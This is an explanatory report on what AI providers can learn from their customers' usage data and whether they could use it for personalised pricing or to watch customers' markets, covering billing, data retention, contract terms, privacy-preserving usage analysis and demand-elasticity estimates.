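# AI providers' access to customer usage data, price discrimination and market surveillance

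## What do AI providers sell, and what are price discrimination and market surveillance?

An AI provider runs AI models on its own or rented computers and sells access to them. Some customers use a chat application such as ChatGPT. Businesses often connect their own software through an API, an interface that lets a program send requests to the model and receive answers. Every request goes to the provider's machines, so the provider is well placed to learn what its customers are doing. It receives customer content, meaning the text, code and files customers send and the answers they get. It also collects usage metadata, which records how much each customer uses, when, with which model and at what cost. Usage data includes both, plus anything the provider derives from them.

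Price discrimination is selling the same thing to different customers at different prices for reasons other than cost. A provider that can see how heavily a customer relies on its model might work out the highest price that customer would accept. Market surveillance here means a provider's use of its customers' usage data to learn about their markets, possibly in order to enter them. How realistic either concern is depends partly on which intermediary, if any, the customer uses to reach the model, and on how the customer pays.

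### Who sells access to models

*The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025), a study of API use written by economists at universities, Microsoft and Amazon, describes the trade in AI models as a supply chain in which one company can hold several positions. Developers train the models. Anthropic (maker of Claude) and OpenAI (maker of GPT and ChatGPT) keep the parameters of their strongest models secret, so customers can use those models only on terms the developer has accepted. Both sell directly through their own APIs.

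Cloud platforms, chiefly Amazon Web Services (AWS), Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud, rent out computing power and also resell developers' models. Who sees what depends on the arrangement. On Amazon Bedrock, AWS's own service for running models, AWS invoices the customer, and OpenAI warns that its models may cost a different amount there than when bought directly. On the separate Claude Platform on AWS, Anthropic meters the usage. According to Anthropic's *Pricing* page, the company rates the customer's usage at its standard prices, subtracts any negotiated discount and reports the result to AWS every hour. The customer's AWS bill has a single line for Claude, and the detailed breakdown appears in Anthropic's console.

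Other companies, such as Together AI, Cerebras and Groq, host open-weight models, whose parameters the developer has published so that anyone with the hardware can run them. Demirer and colleagues counted 27 companies running models for customers in early 2025 and 90 late that year. Hosts of open-weight models accounted for most of the growth. Some of these models now have more than 20 companies competing to serve them.

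Aggregators route customers' requests to the other kinds of provider. OpenRouter, the leading aggregator, gives software developers a single API for hundreds of models and can choose a host for each request by price or speed. In 2025 it charged a 5.5% fee on prepaid credits, or 5% of the usual cost for customers who used their own account with a provider. It also gave a 1% discount to customers who let it use their API calls in its rankings, which amounts to a low, explicit price for usage data. *Token Arena* (2026) benchmarks 78 publicly available model services, of which only 13 are the leading developers' own and four are aggregators.

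### How they bill

Providers measure API use in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and quote prices per million. They charge separately for input (what the customer sends) and output (what the model writes). OpenAI's *Flagship models* price list puts GPT-6.2 Astra at $8 for input and $40 for output, and Anthropic charges the same for Claude Fable 5.2. Anthropic's cheapest current model, Claude Haiku 5.5, starts at $0.10 for input and $0.50 for output. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (Du, 2026) found input prices from one cent to $150 per million tokens across 318 models on OpenRouter in March 2026.

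A job that sends 50,000 tokens to Claude Opus 5.5 and gets 15,000 back costs 20 cents for the input, at $4 per million tokens, and 30 cents for the output, at $20 per million. Every customer sees the same prices, including the options to pay half as much by waiting for batch processing or twice as much for fast mode.

Providers can earn very different margins on customers who pay the same price per token. *Learning the Cost of Reliable Inference* (2026) starts from the observation that providers typically fix a price per token, although their cost of serving a request depends heavily on the task. The price of the same work can also change while the token price stays the same. Anthropic notes, for example, that its newer models split the same text into roughly 30% more tokens than its older ones.

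Subscriptions charge a flat fee for usage up to a cap, instead of charging by use. Claude Pro costs $20 a month, according to Anthropic's *Choosing a Claude plan* page. The Max plan costs $100 a month and has five times Pro's usage limits. Subscribers who reach their limit can continue at standard API rates. OpenAI's *Pricing* page for ChatGPT lists plans from a free tier to Enterprise, including a business plan that has no seat fee and bills only by use. With a flat fee, light users pay far more per token than heavy users, but the difference comes from their own usage.

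Large customers negotiate their prices. Anthropic settles volume discounts case by case, and OpenAI bills some ChatGPT Enterprise customers by the token, less any discount in their agreement. In *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, Herrera and Kahn (2026) report from the company's share prospectus that enterprise customers paying by consumption brought in about $13.1 billion of its $16.28 billion revenue in the first half of 2026. Many of Anthropic's customers can cut their use or leave at short notice, but the company has been steering enterprises towards multi-year deals that they cannot cancel, which offer cheaper tokens in return for a minimum spend. Because the discounts are private, an outsider cannot tell from the public price list what each customer pays.

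### What a customer would pay

Willingness to pay is the highest price at which a customer would still buy. Consumer surplus is the difference between willingness to pay and the price the customer actually pays. Here the term also covers business buyers. A company that would pay $100 for a service and gets it for $60 has a surplus of $40.

Price elasticity is the percentage change in the quantity buyers purchase when the price changes by one percent. At an elasticity of one (economists often drop the minus sign), a small price cut leaves revenue about the same, because the extra sales make up for the lower price. Demirer and colleagues estimate that the short-run elasticity for tokens is just above one, using day-to-day price differences between companies that serve the same model. They call the estimate preliminary because prices may themselves have been responding to demand. The estimate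 also comes from a setting where buyers can get the same model elsewhere. A customer whose product depends on a closed model with one seller may well react much less to a price change.

An average like this is of limited use to a seller who wants to discriminate. What pays is knowing how customers differ, as a small example shows. Suppose four equally large groups of customers value a service at $100, $60, $40 and $20, and each customer costs $10 to serve. Counting one customer per group, the provider's options look like this:

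| Pricing | Groups that buy | Profit | Consumer surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 for everyone | 1 | $90 | $0 |
| $60 for everyone | 2 | $100 | $40 |
| $40 for everyone | 3 | $90 | $80 |
| $20 for everyone | 4 | $40 | $140 |
| Each group pays its full value | 4 | $180 | $0 |

The best single price is $60, for a profit of $100. The $100 group keeps a surplus of $40, and the two lowest groups don't buy, although both value the service at more than it costs to provide. Cutting the price to $40 would bring in the third group, but revenue would stay at $120 and costs would rise by $10.

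If the provider instead knows every customer's willingness to pay and charges exactly that, profit rises to $180, everyone gets the service, and no buyer has any surplus left. Half of the extra $80 comes from charging the $100 group more. The other half is new value from sales to groups that the single price had shut out. Whether this outcome is better depends on how one weighs buyers' interests against sellers'.

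### Degrees of price discrimination

Economists call the practice in the last row first-degree price discrimination. *Personalised Pricing* (Poort and Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2021) treats it as a simplified benchmark, because sellers are unlikely ever to know exactly how much each buyer is willing to pay.

Third-degree discrimination is easier for the seller, who only has to sort buyers into groups by some visible characteristic, as with student discounts. In the example, suppose the provider can recognise the $100 group but cannot tell the other three apart. It maximises profit, at $150, by charging the $100 group $100 and everyone else $40. The $60 group is better off than under the single price because it now pays $40, while the $100 group loses its whole surplus.

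With better data, a seller can divide customers into smaller groups, which brings its pricing closer to first-degree price discrimination. Setting a customer's price from data about that customer is called personalised pricing. When the data are personal, the US Federal Trade Commission calls this surveillance pricing.

Second-degree price discrimination requires no information about individual buyers. The seller offers a menu of options, and buyers sort themselves by what they choose. Poort and Zuiderveen Borgesius give the example of cinema popcorn, which is cheaper per gram in a bigger box. Volume discounts on tokens work the same way, and cheaper rates for slower service may too. A batch discount counts as discrimination only to the extent that it exceeds what the provider saves by running the work at off-peak times, and outsiders rarely know how much that is.

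Dynamic pricing differs from price discrimination. An airline that raises fares as a plane fills up is responding to supply and demand, and everyone who books at that moment faces the higher fare. To a buyer, the two can look identical. Poort and Zuiderveen Borgesius point out that a traveller who returns to a website and finds a more expensive ticket may be seeing the effect of a fuller plane, or may be being charged more for having looked before. Similarly, an AI customer whose renewal quote goes up may not know whether the provider is short of computing power or has noticed that the customer cannot easily leave.

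### When price discrimination works

Poort and Zuiderveen Borgesius list three conditions for price discrimination. The seller must be able to tell customers apart, it must have enough market power to price above marginal cost (the cost of supplying one more unit), and resale must be impractical, expensive or forbidden. If resale were easy, customers who get the low price could sell to the rest.

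An AI provider can easily tell which account sent a request, but knowing what the account holder would pay is much harder.

The evidence on market power is mixed. Kahn and Herrera report that Anthropic took in $16.28 billion in one half-year and spent $2.4 billion serving tokens to customers. That is a wide gap, but it has to help pay for the $9.7 billion Anthropic also spent on computing for research and development. Demirer and colleagues found that open-weight models were about 90% cheaper than closed models with similar benchmark performance, yet open-weight models' share of tokens stayed below 30%. Many buyers are evidently willing to pay much more for something the benchmarks don't measure.

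Competition has still been growing. Du tracks the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which adds up the squared market shares of all sellers and reaches 10,000 for a monopoly. The index fell from 4,558 in early 2023 to 2,086 in early 2026, as OpenAI's share dropped from 65% to 34%. Du calls the 2026 figure "moderately concentrated", which is correct under the old US merger guidelines, which set the threshold for a highly concentrated market at 2,500. The 2023 guidelines lowered that threshold to 1,800, so the market still counts as highly concentrated.

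Du argues that tokens can't have a second-hand market as books do, because a token is used up in answering a request. A company with a cheap contract could still resell access by passing other people's requests through its own account, much as an aggregator does openly. To prevent this, the provider relies on contract terms and on its ability to detect resale, which requires looking at usage data.

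### Watching customers' markets

In this report, "market surveillance" means a supplier watching its own customers. The term also has official meanings. In European product law, including the EU's AI Act, it means public authorities checking whether goods on sale meet safety rules. In finance, it means regulators monitoring trades for manipulation and insider dealing.

AI providers' access to usage data matters because they also sell finished products. Anthropic, for example, offers Claude Docs, Slides, Sheets, Design and Security as well as its models, so a software company that builds a spreadsheet tool or a security scanner on Claude is buying from a firm that sells something similar. As far as its contracts allow, such a supplier could see which kinds of application are growing fast or how a successful one works. The overlap in products shows that providers compete with some of their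 customers, but it is not evidence that customer data shaped any of those products.

A customer can worry about being charged more without worrying about being watched by a future rival, and vice versa. A hospital that uses a model to draft letters has little reason to fear competition from its supplier, but it could still pay more than a neighbouring hospital for the same tokens. A start-up with a fixed price for three years is safe from a personalised increase until the contract ends, but its supplier could still launch a competing product next month. The two worries become connected when the provider has already entered the customer's market. It then has a reason to raise that customer's price even beyond what the customer is willing to pay, because it may recover the lost sale through its own product.

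## What can a provider see of its customers' usage, and what may it do with it?

Encryption protects a customer's request on its way to the provider and on the provider's disks, but the provider's machines ordinarily decrypt it so the model can process it. Most customers therefore depend on the provider's promises to delete content after a while and to use it only for certain purposes. Those promises cover some kinds of usage data much better than others.

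### What each layer reveals

Take an imaginary start-up that sells claims-handling software to insurers. Its software sends every claim to a provider's model, which drafts a decision.

The billing records give the provider the start-up's name, payment details and monthly spending on each model. A bill that triples in a quarter suggests the start-up is winning customers, while a bill that halves in a week suggests it has lost a big customer or moved its traffic to another provider. Billing records don't show what the software does, but the provider keeps them for years because companies have to keep invoices for tax and accounting.

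A provider can use request metadata to infer what a customer's product does and how much it is used. Suppose the start-up sends 20,000 requests a day, nearly all in American office hours, each with about 4,000 input tokens and 300 output tokens. Suppose also that 3,000 of the input tokens in each request come from the prompt cache, which stores recently processed text for reuse at a lower price. The provider can infer that every request opens with the same 3,000 tokens of instructions, followed by about 1,000 tokens of new material, or a page and a half of text. The long inputs, short outputs and office-hours timing suggest that office staff are using the product to work through documents. If the software makes one request per document, the provider also knows roughly how many documents the start-up's customers handle, which the start-up may never have published.

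Some of what providers class as metadata is close to content. OpenAI's *Your data* page defines "system data" as account data, metadata and usage data that contain no customer content. Its examples include billing information, usage statistics, support requests and structured output schemas. Such a schema is a template that makes the model answer in fixed fields. The start-up's schema might have fields for estimated loss, fraud score and reason for refusal, and anyone who read it could describe the product fairly well. OpenAI lets customers choose the region where it stores their content, but the choice does not cover system data.

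Customer content shows how the product works. The system prompt, the standing instructions that the developer places before each user's message, might contain the start-up's rules for when a claim goes to a human. Attached files might include an insurer's policy manual or thousands of past claims. With the system prompt and a few hundred requests, a competitor could copy a good part of the product.

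Labels are categories that a provider's own models assign to customer content. Providers run these models, called classifiers, mainly to catch abuse, but the same technique can tag a request as "insurance" or "document review". Labels are more useful for commercial analysis than the text itself, because staff can review a list of customers by industry, task and monthly growth but would not read 20,000 claims a day. OpenAI's abuse monitoring logs may already contain classifier outputs alongside prompts and responses, and the company describes those outputs as metadata derived from customer content.

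### How the view changes with the arrangement

By default, OpenAI keeps API customers' content in those logs for up to 30 days. Anthropic's *How long do you store my organization's data?* gives the same period, with exceptions for legal duties, enforcement of its usage policy and features that need longer storage. Some features can keep data much longer. OpenAI keeps uploaded files until the customer deletes them or they expire, and anything stored through its Assistants API indefinitely unless the customer deletes it. Anthropic keeps an activity feed, which customers can read through its Compliance API, for six years, according to its *API and data retention* page.

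Under zero data retention, the provider does not store content after answering. OpenAI customers have to apply for this, and it does not cover batch jobs, file storage or fine-tuning. Encrypted data from the prompt cache can stay on the machine for up to 24 hours, and OpenAI keeps any image that its scanners flag as possible child sexual abuse material. Classifiers still check each request. Usage metadata is unaffected, so the provider can still follow the start-up's growth day by day without storing its text.

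In 2026 the strongest models became harder to use with zero data retention. Since June 9, Anthropic has required 30 days' retention for what it calls covered models, a group that now includes Claude Fable 5.2. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* (2026) justifies the requirement by citing attacks that show up only across many requests, such as sending hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden prompt until one works. Under Anthropic's *Service Specific Terms*, the requirement overrides any zero-retention agreement. Two months later, Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) contrasted the policy with OpenAI's decision to keep offering zero retention.

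The two companies have since moved towards similar designs. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes a system in which the logs stay on infrastructure the customer controls, automated checks run over them, and OpenAI learns only the category and severity of an alert. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes a version that sends alerts straight to the customer. Anthropic designed it with more than 100 customers, including large US banks. According to Anthropic's *Covered Models* page, eligible customers can use the Fable models with zero retention while this version rolls out. OpenAI reserves the right to withdraw zero retention from a particular customer for a particular model, with written notice.

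These retention limits matter less for pricing and product planning than the attention they get suggests. Within thirty days, a provider can classify a customer's requests and add up the results, and it can keep the totals after deleting the text. Access rules do more to limit these uses. By default, no Anthropic employee can read the conversations the company retains from covered models. A small group of approved reviewers can open flagged ones, and a log they cannot alter records each time they do. A sales team would therefore have trouble browsing customers' prompts unnoticed before a renewal.

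When a customer buys a model through a cloud platform, the cloud company may hold the customer's data instead of the developer. According to Anthropic's terms, Anthropic has no technical access to customers' inputs or outputs on Amazon Bedrock and Google's Vertex AI, except with covered models. Even for those, the retained text stays in Amazon's or Google's systems. On Claude Platform on AWS, however, Anthropic holds the retained data just as it does for its own API. Anthropic sets the price under both arrangements. A customer worried about Anthropic as a future competitor gains some protection from using Bedrock, but Amazon runs the requests there and also sells software.

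Confidential computing is a technical barrier that, if the hardware is sound, prevents a provider from reading its customers' requests. The processor keeps the data encrypted in memory, inside a sealed area that the machine's operator cannot inspect, and produces a signed statement of which software is running there. The customer's software checks this statement before sending the key that unlocks the request. The provider can still count and time the requests, and it needs some measure of use to bill customers. The sealed software might also include a classifier that sends labels outside the sealed area, so the customer has to know what that software does.

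A customer that runs an open-weight model on its own hardware sends the model's developer no usage data. If the customer rents the same model from a hosting company, the host has the access to usage data that a provider usually has.

| Arrangement | Who can process readable content | Who holds usage metadata |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's API, default settings | Developer, which usually keeps it for up to 30 days | Developer |
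| Developer's API, zero retention | Developer, only while answering | Developer |
| Zero retention with logs in the customer's cloud | Developer while answering, then automated checks | Developer, plus any safety alerts it receives |
| Same model on Amazon Bedrock | Amazon | Amazon, and the developer as far as the two agree |
| Confidential computing | Nobody outside the sealed area | Provider |
| Open-weight model on the customer's own hardware | Customer | Customer |

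### What the contracts allow

Providers advertise that they don't train models on business customers' data. That promise alone does little to prevent price discrimination or market surveillance, because a provider can use the data to set prices or plan products without training a model on it. Protection depends on whether the contract also limits other uses and whether those limits cover metadata.

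Under the May 2025 version of its contract, OpenAI could use customer content only as necessary to provide the service, comply with the law, enforce its policies and prevent abuse. It could not use content to develop or improve its services unless the customer explicitly agreed. Pricing and product planning fit none of the permitted purposes. But the agreement defined customer content as inputs and outputs and had no clause on usage metadata. According to ConductAtlas, a website that tracks changes in companies' terms, a new version took effect on January 1, 2026. OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), which override the main agreement where the two conflict, do not mention pricing, product planning or OpenAI's own use of metadata.

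A customer might fall back on the confidentiality clause. The 2025 version covered any business information that the recipient should reasonably understand to be confidential, and a start-up's request volumes arguably qualify. OpenAI could answer that the clause protects what one party discloses to the other, whereas OpenAI measures usage itself, as it must to bill for it. Both readings are plausible, and a public ruling is unlikely because the agreement sends most disputes to private arbitration.

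In its data processing addendum, OpenAI (2025) commits to processing customer data only to deliver the service. But the addendum defines customer data as personal data, so this commitment doesn't cover a company's monthly token total.

Labels are the most contested layer. On its enterprise privacy page, OpenAI reserves the right to run any business data through automated classifiers, "including to better understand how our services are used". OpenAI says there that the resulting classifications are metadata and contain no business data. The clause was still in place on July 26, 2026, according to ConductAtlas' *OpenAI Enterprise Privacy*, which quotes it. So OpenAI may turn protected content into labels that fall outside the protection. A customer could object that running a classifier over content is itself a use of that content, and that the contract does not list understanding usage as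 a permitted purpose. The 2025 agreement supports that argument because it does not list the privacy page as part of the contract. But OpenAI is unlikely to regard a practice it has publicly announced as a breach.

Anthropic's terms have a similar structure. The version of its *Commercial Terms of Service* for US federal buyers forbids it to train models on customer content and makes that content the customer's confidential information, which Anthropic may use only to exercise its rights and perform its obligations under the contract. The confidentiality limit, not the training ban, would stop a product team from mining prompts for ideas. It has an exception for anything Anthropic develops independently, and an outsider would struggle to tell whether something was developed that way. According to ConductAtlas' *Anthropic Commercial Terms*, the public version dates from June 2025, had not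 changed by October 2026, and lets Anthropic change its prices with 30 days' notice.

Anthropic's *Data Processing Addendum* (2025) defines customer data as information "submitted through the Services", which leaves out the counts and timestamps that Anthropic generates. For covered models on cloud platforms, Anthropic goes further and promises to handle inputs, outputs and "other data regarding Customer's use" on the customer's behalf, under the same addendum. A participant in lebovic's forum thread, *Anthropic requires 30 day data retention for Fable and Mythos*, quoted Anthropic as promising not to use the retained data "for any non-safety-related purpose". That would rule out using it for pricing and product planning, but the quotation is second-hand and Anthropic's service terms do not repeat the promise.

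Anthropic prohibits customers from using its services to build a competing product, and OpenAI prohibits them, with narrow exceptions, from using outputs to develop competing models. Neither company promises in return to stay out of its customers' markets.

The cloud companies also treat customer content differently from other data, and some are more open about how they use the other data. Microsoft's data protection addendum, in its 2025 wording, let the company compile statistics from usage logs, without analysing the content, for its own business operations, including forecasting, capacity planning and product strategy. Google's cloud terms restricted its use of customer data to providing the service and barred training on it without permission. Its privacy notice separately covered "service data", such as usage and billing details, which Google could use to improve its services and recommend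 products. Amazon's customer agreement limited its use of content to running the services and obeying the law. Microsoft's wording is the least reassuring of these for a software company, but also the most informative, since it confirms that usage statistics feed into product decisions.

A provider that breaks these promises risks regulatory action as well as a contract dispute. The US Federal Trade Commission warned model providers in 2024 that it could treat broken confidentiality commitments as unlawful.

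Customers can also give up this protection by joining Anthropic's opt-in Development Partner Program. The service terms let Anthropic use what participants submit "in connection with Anthropic's products and services", including to train models, which is broad enough to cover product planning. In practice, according to Anthropic's *About the Development Partner Program*, the scheme covers only sessions of Claude Code, the company's programming tool, on Anthropic's own API. Anthropic stores the data for up to two years, even if the customer leaves earlier, and does not link data it uses for training to other customer information. Accounts with zero retention and customers who come through Bedrock or Vertex cannot join. A single administrator can enrol the whole organisation. Until July 2025, Anthropic gave participants a discount on each token, including nine cents per million tokens read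 from the cache, and organisations that left the programme lost the discount.

### Studying usage without reading it

Providers also want to know what their customers do as a group, and they have developed methods to find out without anyone reading individual conversations.

Anthropic analyses usage with Clio, which Tamkin and colleagues introduced in 2024. A Claude model first reads each conversation and records a few attributes, such as the language and a one-sentence summary of what the user wanted, and is instructed to leave out identifying details. Software then converts the summaries into lists of numbers, which it uses to group similar summaries into clusters. Claude writes a title and description for each cluster and arranges the clusters into a hierarchy, so that "debug a website" might sit under "web development". Clio discards clusters with too few users or conversations, and Claude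 removes any descriptions that still reveal private information, so analysts see only what remains.

In a test on synthetic conversations with known topics, Clio recovered the mix of topics with 94% accuracy. In a million real conversations on Claude.ai, more than a tenth were about building web and mobile applications. Anthropic's *Commercial Customers* help pages include an article on Clio, and Anthropic has used the same approach on API traffic for its Economic Index, a series of reports on which tasks people give to AI.

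OpenAI's researchers sort messages into fixed categories. For *How People Use ChatGPT* (2025), Chatterji and colleagues sampled about a million messages from consumer accounts, removed personal details automatically, and had a model label each message by topic and by whether it concerned work. No researcher read the messages. Fixed categories make months easy to compare, but they miss uses nobody thought to list, which clustering can find.

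Neither method offers a mathematical guarantee. Differential privacy does. A procedure *M* satisfies it with parameter ε if, for any two datasets *D* and *D′* that differ in a single record, and any set *S* of possible results,

Pr[*M*(*D*) ∈ *S*] ≤ e^ε × Pr[*M*(*D′*) ∈ *S*].

Under differential privacy, adding or removing one record barely changes the chance of any given result, so the result reveals little about that record. Systems achieve this by adding random noise. Urania, which Google researchers presented in 2025, applies the idea to chat logs. It clusters conversations with a noisy algorithm, uses noisy counts to find keywords that many conversations in a cluster share, and has a language model describe the cluster from those keywords alone, without seeing any conversations. The descriptions lose detail because the noise hides rare topics.

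For a business customer, the protection that differential privacy offers depends on what counts as a record. If a record is one conversation, an ε of 0.1 means that a single conversation can change the probability of any result by a factor of at most about 1.1. For *k* conversations from the same source, the limit rises to e^(*k*ε). A start-up with 1,000 conversations in the data would have a limit of e^100, or roughly 10^43, which is too large to protect it. Clio's thresholds have the same weakness if they count people or conversations. One large customer with thousands of users could fill a cluster by itself, and its product would appear in the results as if it were a general trend.

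Before any aggregation, all of these methods also have a model read each conversation and write notes on it, and the provider knows which account the conversation came from. Internal rules determine whether anyone links those notes to billing records, and the published results look the same either way.

A provider could do better by counting organisations and showing its product teams only clusters that include usage from, say, 20 unrelated companies. That would hide the start-up, but the teams could still see that 20 companies are paying for help with insurance claims and that their usage doubles every few months, which is most of what a firm would want to know when deciding whether to enter the market.

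## How could usage data reveal what a customer would pay?

On Claude Opus 5.5, the imaginary claims start-up's traffic would cost about $440 a day before any cache discount. Each of its 20,000 daily requests costs 1.6 cents for input and 0.6 cents for output. Anthropic could infer from that bill that the start-up values a typical request at 2.2 cents or more, since it keeps sending them. But a start-up that would leave at 2.3 cents sends the same requests at the same hours as one that would stay at $3, so Anthropic couldn't tell them apart from their usage until the price went up.

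To estimate willingness to pay, a provider has to see how customers respond to different prices, and the price changes must have some cause other than demand. It then fits a demand curve to the responses, lets the curve differ between kinds of customer, and revises its estimate for each customer as new purchases come in.

### What one price list reveals

A price list with several options reveals a little more about a customer than a single price does. If the start-up has considered Anthropic's half-price batch processing and double-price fast mode and uses neither, avoiding the batch delay must be worth at least 1.1 cents per request to it, and the extra speed of fast mode less than 2.2 cents. Choices like these put limits on what speed is worth to a customer, but they don't show how much the customer would pay rather than lose the service.

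McDougall and Sankaralingam (2026), in *Pricing Time, Not Just Tokens*, model buyers who privately know their willingness to pay, how many tasks they have and how much they mind waiting. If the seller offers hardware tiers of different speeds, buyers sort themselves by impatience, and the seller only has to work out willingness to pay within each tier. In the model, the best price per task does not depend on how many tasks a buyer has. When they calibrated the model to real chips, the sorting result held in 83% of 105 configurations. TSE Reflect's *How should AI be priced?* (2026), from the Toulouse School of Economics, describes research on price menus in which heavy users often pay less per token. Theorists have not settled how a provider should use volume in setting prices, though volume is the easiest thing for it to observe.

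Anthropic has published figures that might look like a way to measure price sensitivity without changing any prices. For *The Anthropic Economic Index report* (2025), Appel, McCrory and colleagues sampled a million API records from August 2025, each a prompt and its response. The customers in the pool accounted for about half of Anthropic's direct API use. Using automated labelling like Clio's, they matched each record to a task in O*NET, the US government's catalogue of occupations and their tasks. Longer tasks use more tokens and so cost more, so they could compare a task's cost with how often it appeared.

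Across occupational categories, a 1% higher average cost was associated with about 3% more use. Computing and mathematical tasks cost over 50% more than sales tasks, yet they accounted for 44% of the records. When Appel and colleagues controlled for occupational category and for how people work with Claude on each task, a 1% higher cost was associated with 0.29% less use. Cost explained very little of the variation in use that remained after these controls (partial R² = 0.025).

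The second figure has the sign and size of a plausible price elasticity. Appel and colleagues interpret it, with a warning that it is preliminary, as suggesting that a 10% cost reduction would raise use by only about 3%. But the figure comes from comparing different tasks, and no customer faced a new price. Reviewing a contract takes more tokens than sorting an email, and companies receive more emails than contracts, so contract review would be both longer and rarer even if tokens were free. Coding could distort the comparison in the opposite direction, because it takes many tokens but is also something the models do well, and software companies already have their code in a form they can send. In a footnote, Appel and colleagues distinguish their question from how Claude's total use would respond to competitors' prices.

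### Price changes that demand did not cause

Past prices are a poor guide to what customers would pay if the provider set those prices in response to demand. If a provider raises prices when customers are queuing for capacity, its records will show high prices alongside heavy use, and a naive analyst would conclude that higher prices attract customers. Comparing sales across models has the same flaw, because better models cost more and also sell more.

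The cleanest way to learn what customers would pay is to vary prices at random. The job site ZipRecruiter did this with its quotes to new business customers. Economists studying Uber instead used the rounding of its surge prices, which gave riders in nearly identical conditions different fares. An AI provider could randomise trial offers or renewal quotes.

Failing that, a provider can estimate what customers would pay from price changes caused by its own costs, though these are hard to isolate. OpenAI's *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT‑5.6* reported engineering work that helped cut the cost of serving the model by 20%, and presented new prices for its cheaper versions, Luna and Terra. But Luna's list price fell by 80%, more than that saving can explain.

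Price changes that apply to every customer at once are even less useful. According to the software developer Willison, Google scheduled the price of two Gemini 4 models to double on December 1, 2026. Google can compare each customer's use before and after that date, but it has no customers on the old price for comparison.

Model prices rarely change, so there is usually no way to compare a customer's usage of the same model at different prices. In *Substitution Across LLM API Products in the OpenRouter Market*, a student paper at New York University, Lisk (2026) found that only about 0.02% of the variation in price over 27 weeks on the aggregator OpenRouter came from models changing their own prices. The rest came from differences between models. Demirer and colleagues found that, weighted by usage, closed models changed price in 0.9% of weekly observations and open-weight models in 10.5%.

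A 2026 promotion was a rare exception. OpenAI offered OpenRouter's customers half-price access to GPT-5.6 Terra and Luna from July 27 to August 14. On July 30 it also cut Terra's list price by 20% and Luna's by 80%, so these customers then paid 60% less for Terra and 90% less for Luna than before the promotion. OpenRouter's *GPT 5.6 Discounts & Jevons Paradox* compares daily use during the promotion with daily use in the 19 days before it. A third model, Sol, served as a control because its price did not change.

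| Model | Price, as a multiple of before | Tokens | Implied spending | Implied elasticity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terra | 0.4 | 5.6 | 2.2 | 1.9 |
| Luna | 0.1 | 13.8 | 1.4 | 1.1 |
| Sol | 1 | 1.1 | 1.1 | none |

The last two columns are calculated from the first two, leaving out the three days when the discount was smaller. The elasticity is the logarithm of the change in tokens divided by the logarithm of the change in price, with the sign dropped.

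These are large responses, but they overstate how much new demand a lower price creates. About three quarters of the share that Terra and Luna gained came from other companies' models, and a rival could win some of that back by cutting its own prices. All three models were also less than three weeks old when the promotion began, so their use might have been growing anyway, though Sol's flat line makes that somewhat less likely.

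When the promotion ended, the price of both models doubled, and over the next six days customers used 1.38 times as many tokens per day as during the discount. Comparing only those two periods would misleadingly suggest that demand rises with price.

OpenRouter also tracked individual accounts. Of more than 100,000 customers who used either model during the promotion, about 32% kept using them afterwards and 18% used them at the same rate as before or higher. For a seller interested in personalised pricing, this data is more useful than the average elasticity because it identifies the accounts that carried on at double the price.

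### Fitting a demand curve

For a product that customers either buy or don't, the curve is simple to read. If 60 of every 100 customers accept a price of $100 and 45 accept $120, then 15 have a willingness to pay somewhere between the two. API customers also choose how much to buy, and as the price rises they tend to drop their least valuable jobs first. Economists often describe this with a curve of the form

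log *Q* = *a* − *e* log *p*,

where *Q* is the number of tokens bought, *p* the price, *e* the price elasticity and *a* a constant that captures everything else about demand.

Demirer and colleagues estimated their elasticity of just above one by fitting such a curve to 32,539 observations of open-weight models on OpenRouter, each covering one model hosted by one company on one day. Controlling only for the date gave an estimate of 0.55, which they consider biased because better models are both more expensive and more popular. Comparing prices within the same model raised it to 1.08. Their preferred version, which also controls for lasting differences between hosts and for each model's daily fluctuations, gives 1.11.

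Some of this price sensitivity may come from OpenRouter's software rather than from customers. The software can pick the host partly by price, so a cheaper host can gain traffic without anyone deciding to switch. Demirer and colleagues published a later version of the paper in the *Journal of Economic Perspectives* in 2026, and its abstract no longer includes the elasticity among the findings.

The method also doesn't work for the models customers pay most for. Companies that sell the same closed model charge almost identical prices for it, which Demirer and colleagues attribute to contracts between developers and resellers. When OpenAI cut the prices of Luna and Terra on July 30, Amazon cut them on Bedrock by the same percentages, effective the same day, according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock announces up to 80% lower prices for OpenAI GPT‑5.6 models* (2026). An outsider therefore doesn't see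 the same closed model sold at clearly different prices at the same time. Only the developer can create such a difference, by offering some customers a discount.

Lisk tried to get around the lack of price changes by grouping each company's models into flagship, balanced and value products, whose average prices change from week to week. Some of that change comes from customers switching between models within a group, so the estimated elasticity of 0.78 describes the group, not any single model. The estimate also depends on Lisk's guess that the whole market buys twice as many tokens as OpenRouter handles. With a multiple of 1.5, it rises to 1.10.

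### From elasticity to price

The gap between 0.78 and 1.10 looks small until one uses it to set a price. Suppose each unit costs the seller *c* to supply and sells for *p*. A 1% price rise brings in an extra 1% of *p* on each unit sold, but it also loses *e*% of the units, each of which earned *p* − *c*. At the most profitable price the gain and the loss cancel out, so *p* = *e*(*p* − *c*). Rearranging gives the markup rule:

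*p*/*c* = *e*/(*e* − 1).

| Elasticity | Most profitable price, as a multiple of marginal cost |
|---|---|
| 3 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 2 |
| 1.5 | 3 |
| 1.1 | 11 |
| 1 or below | no finite price |

When the elasticity is below one, a price rise reduces sales by a smaller percentage than it raises the price. Revenue rises and costs fall, so under the rule the seller should keep raising the price forever. Lisk's two estimates therefore imply no finite price in one case and a price of 11 times cost in the other. The preferred estimate from Demirer and colleagues is 1.11 with a standard error of 0.22, so the 95% confidence interval is roughly 0.7 to 1.5. The corresponding prices range from no finite price down to three times cost.

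Measuring elasticity more precisely would not be enough, because it usually changes with the price. If a service sells 100 − *p* units at a price of *p* dollars and costs $10 per unit to provide, then at $20 it sells 80 units, the elasticity is 0.25 and the rule gives no price. The most profitable price is $55, where the elasticity is 1.22 and the rule holds exactly. An elasticity below one at today's price means only that the price is lower than the one that would maximise immediate profit. A provider that wants to grow quickly may have chosen such a price on purpose.

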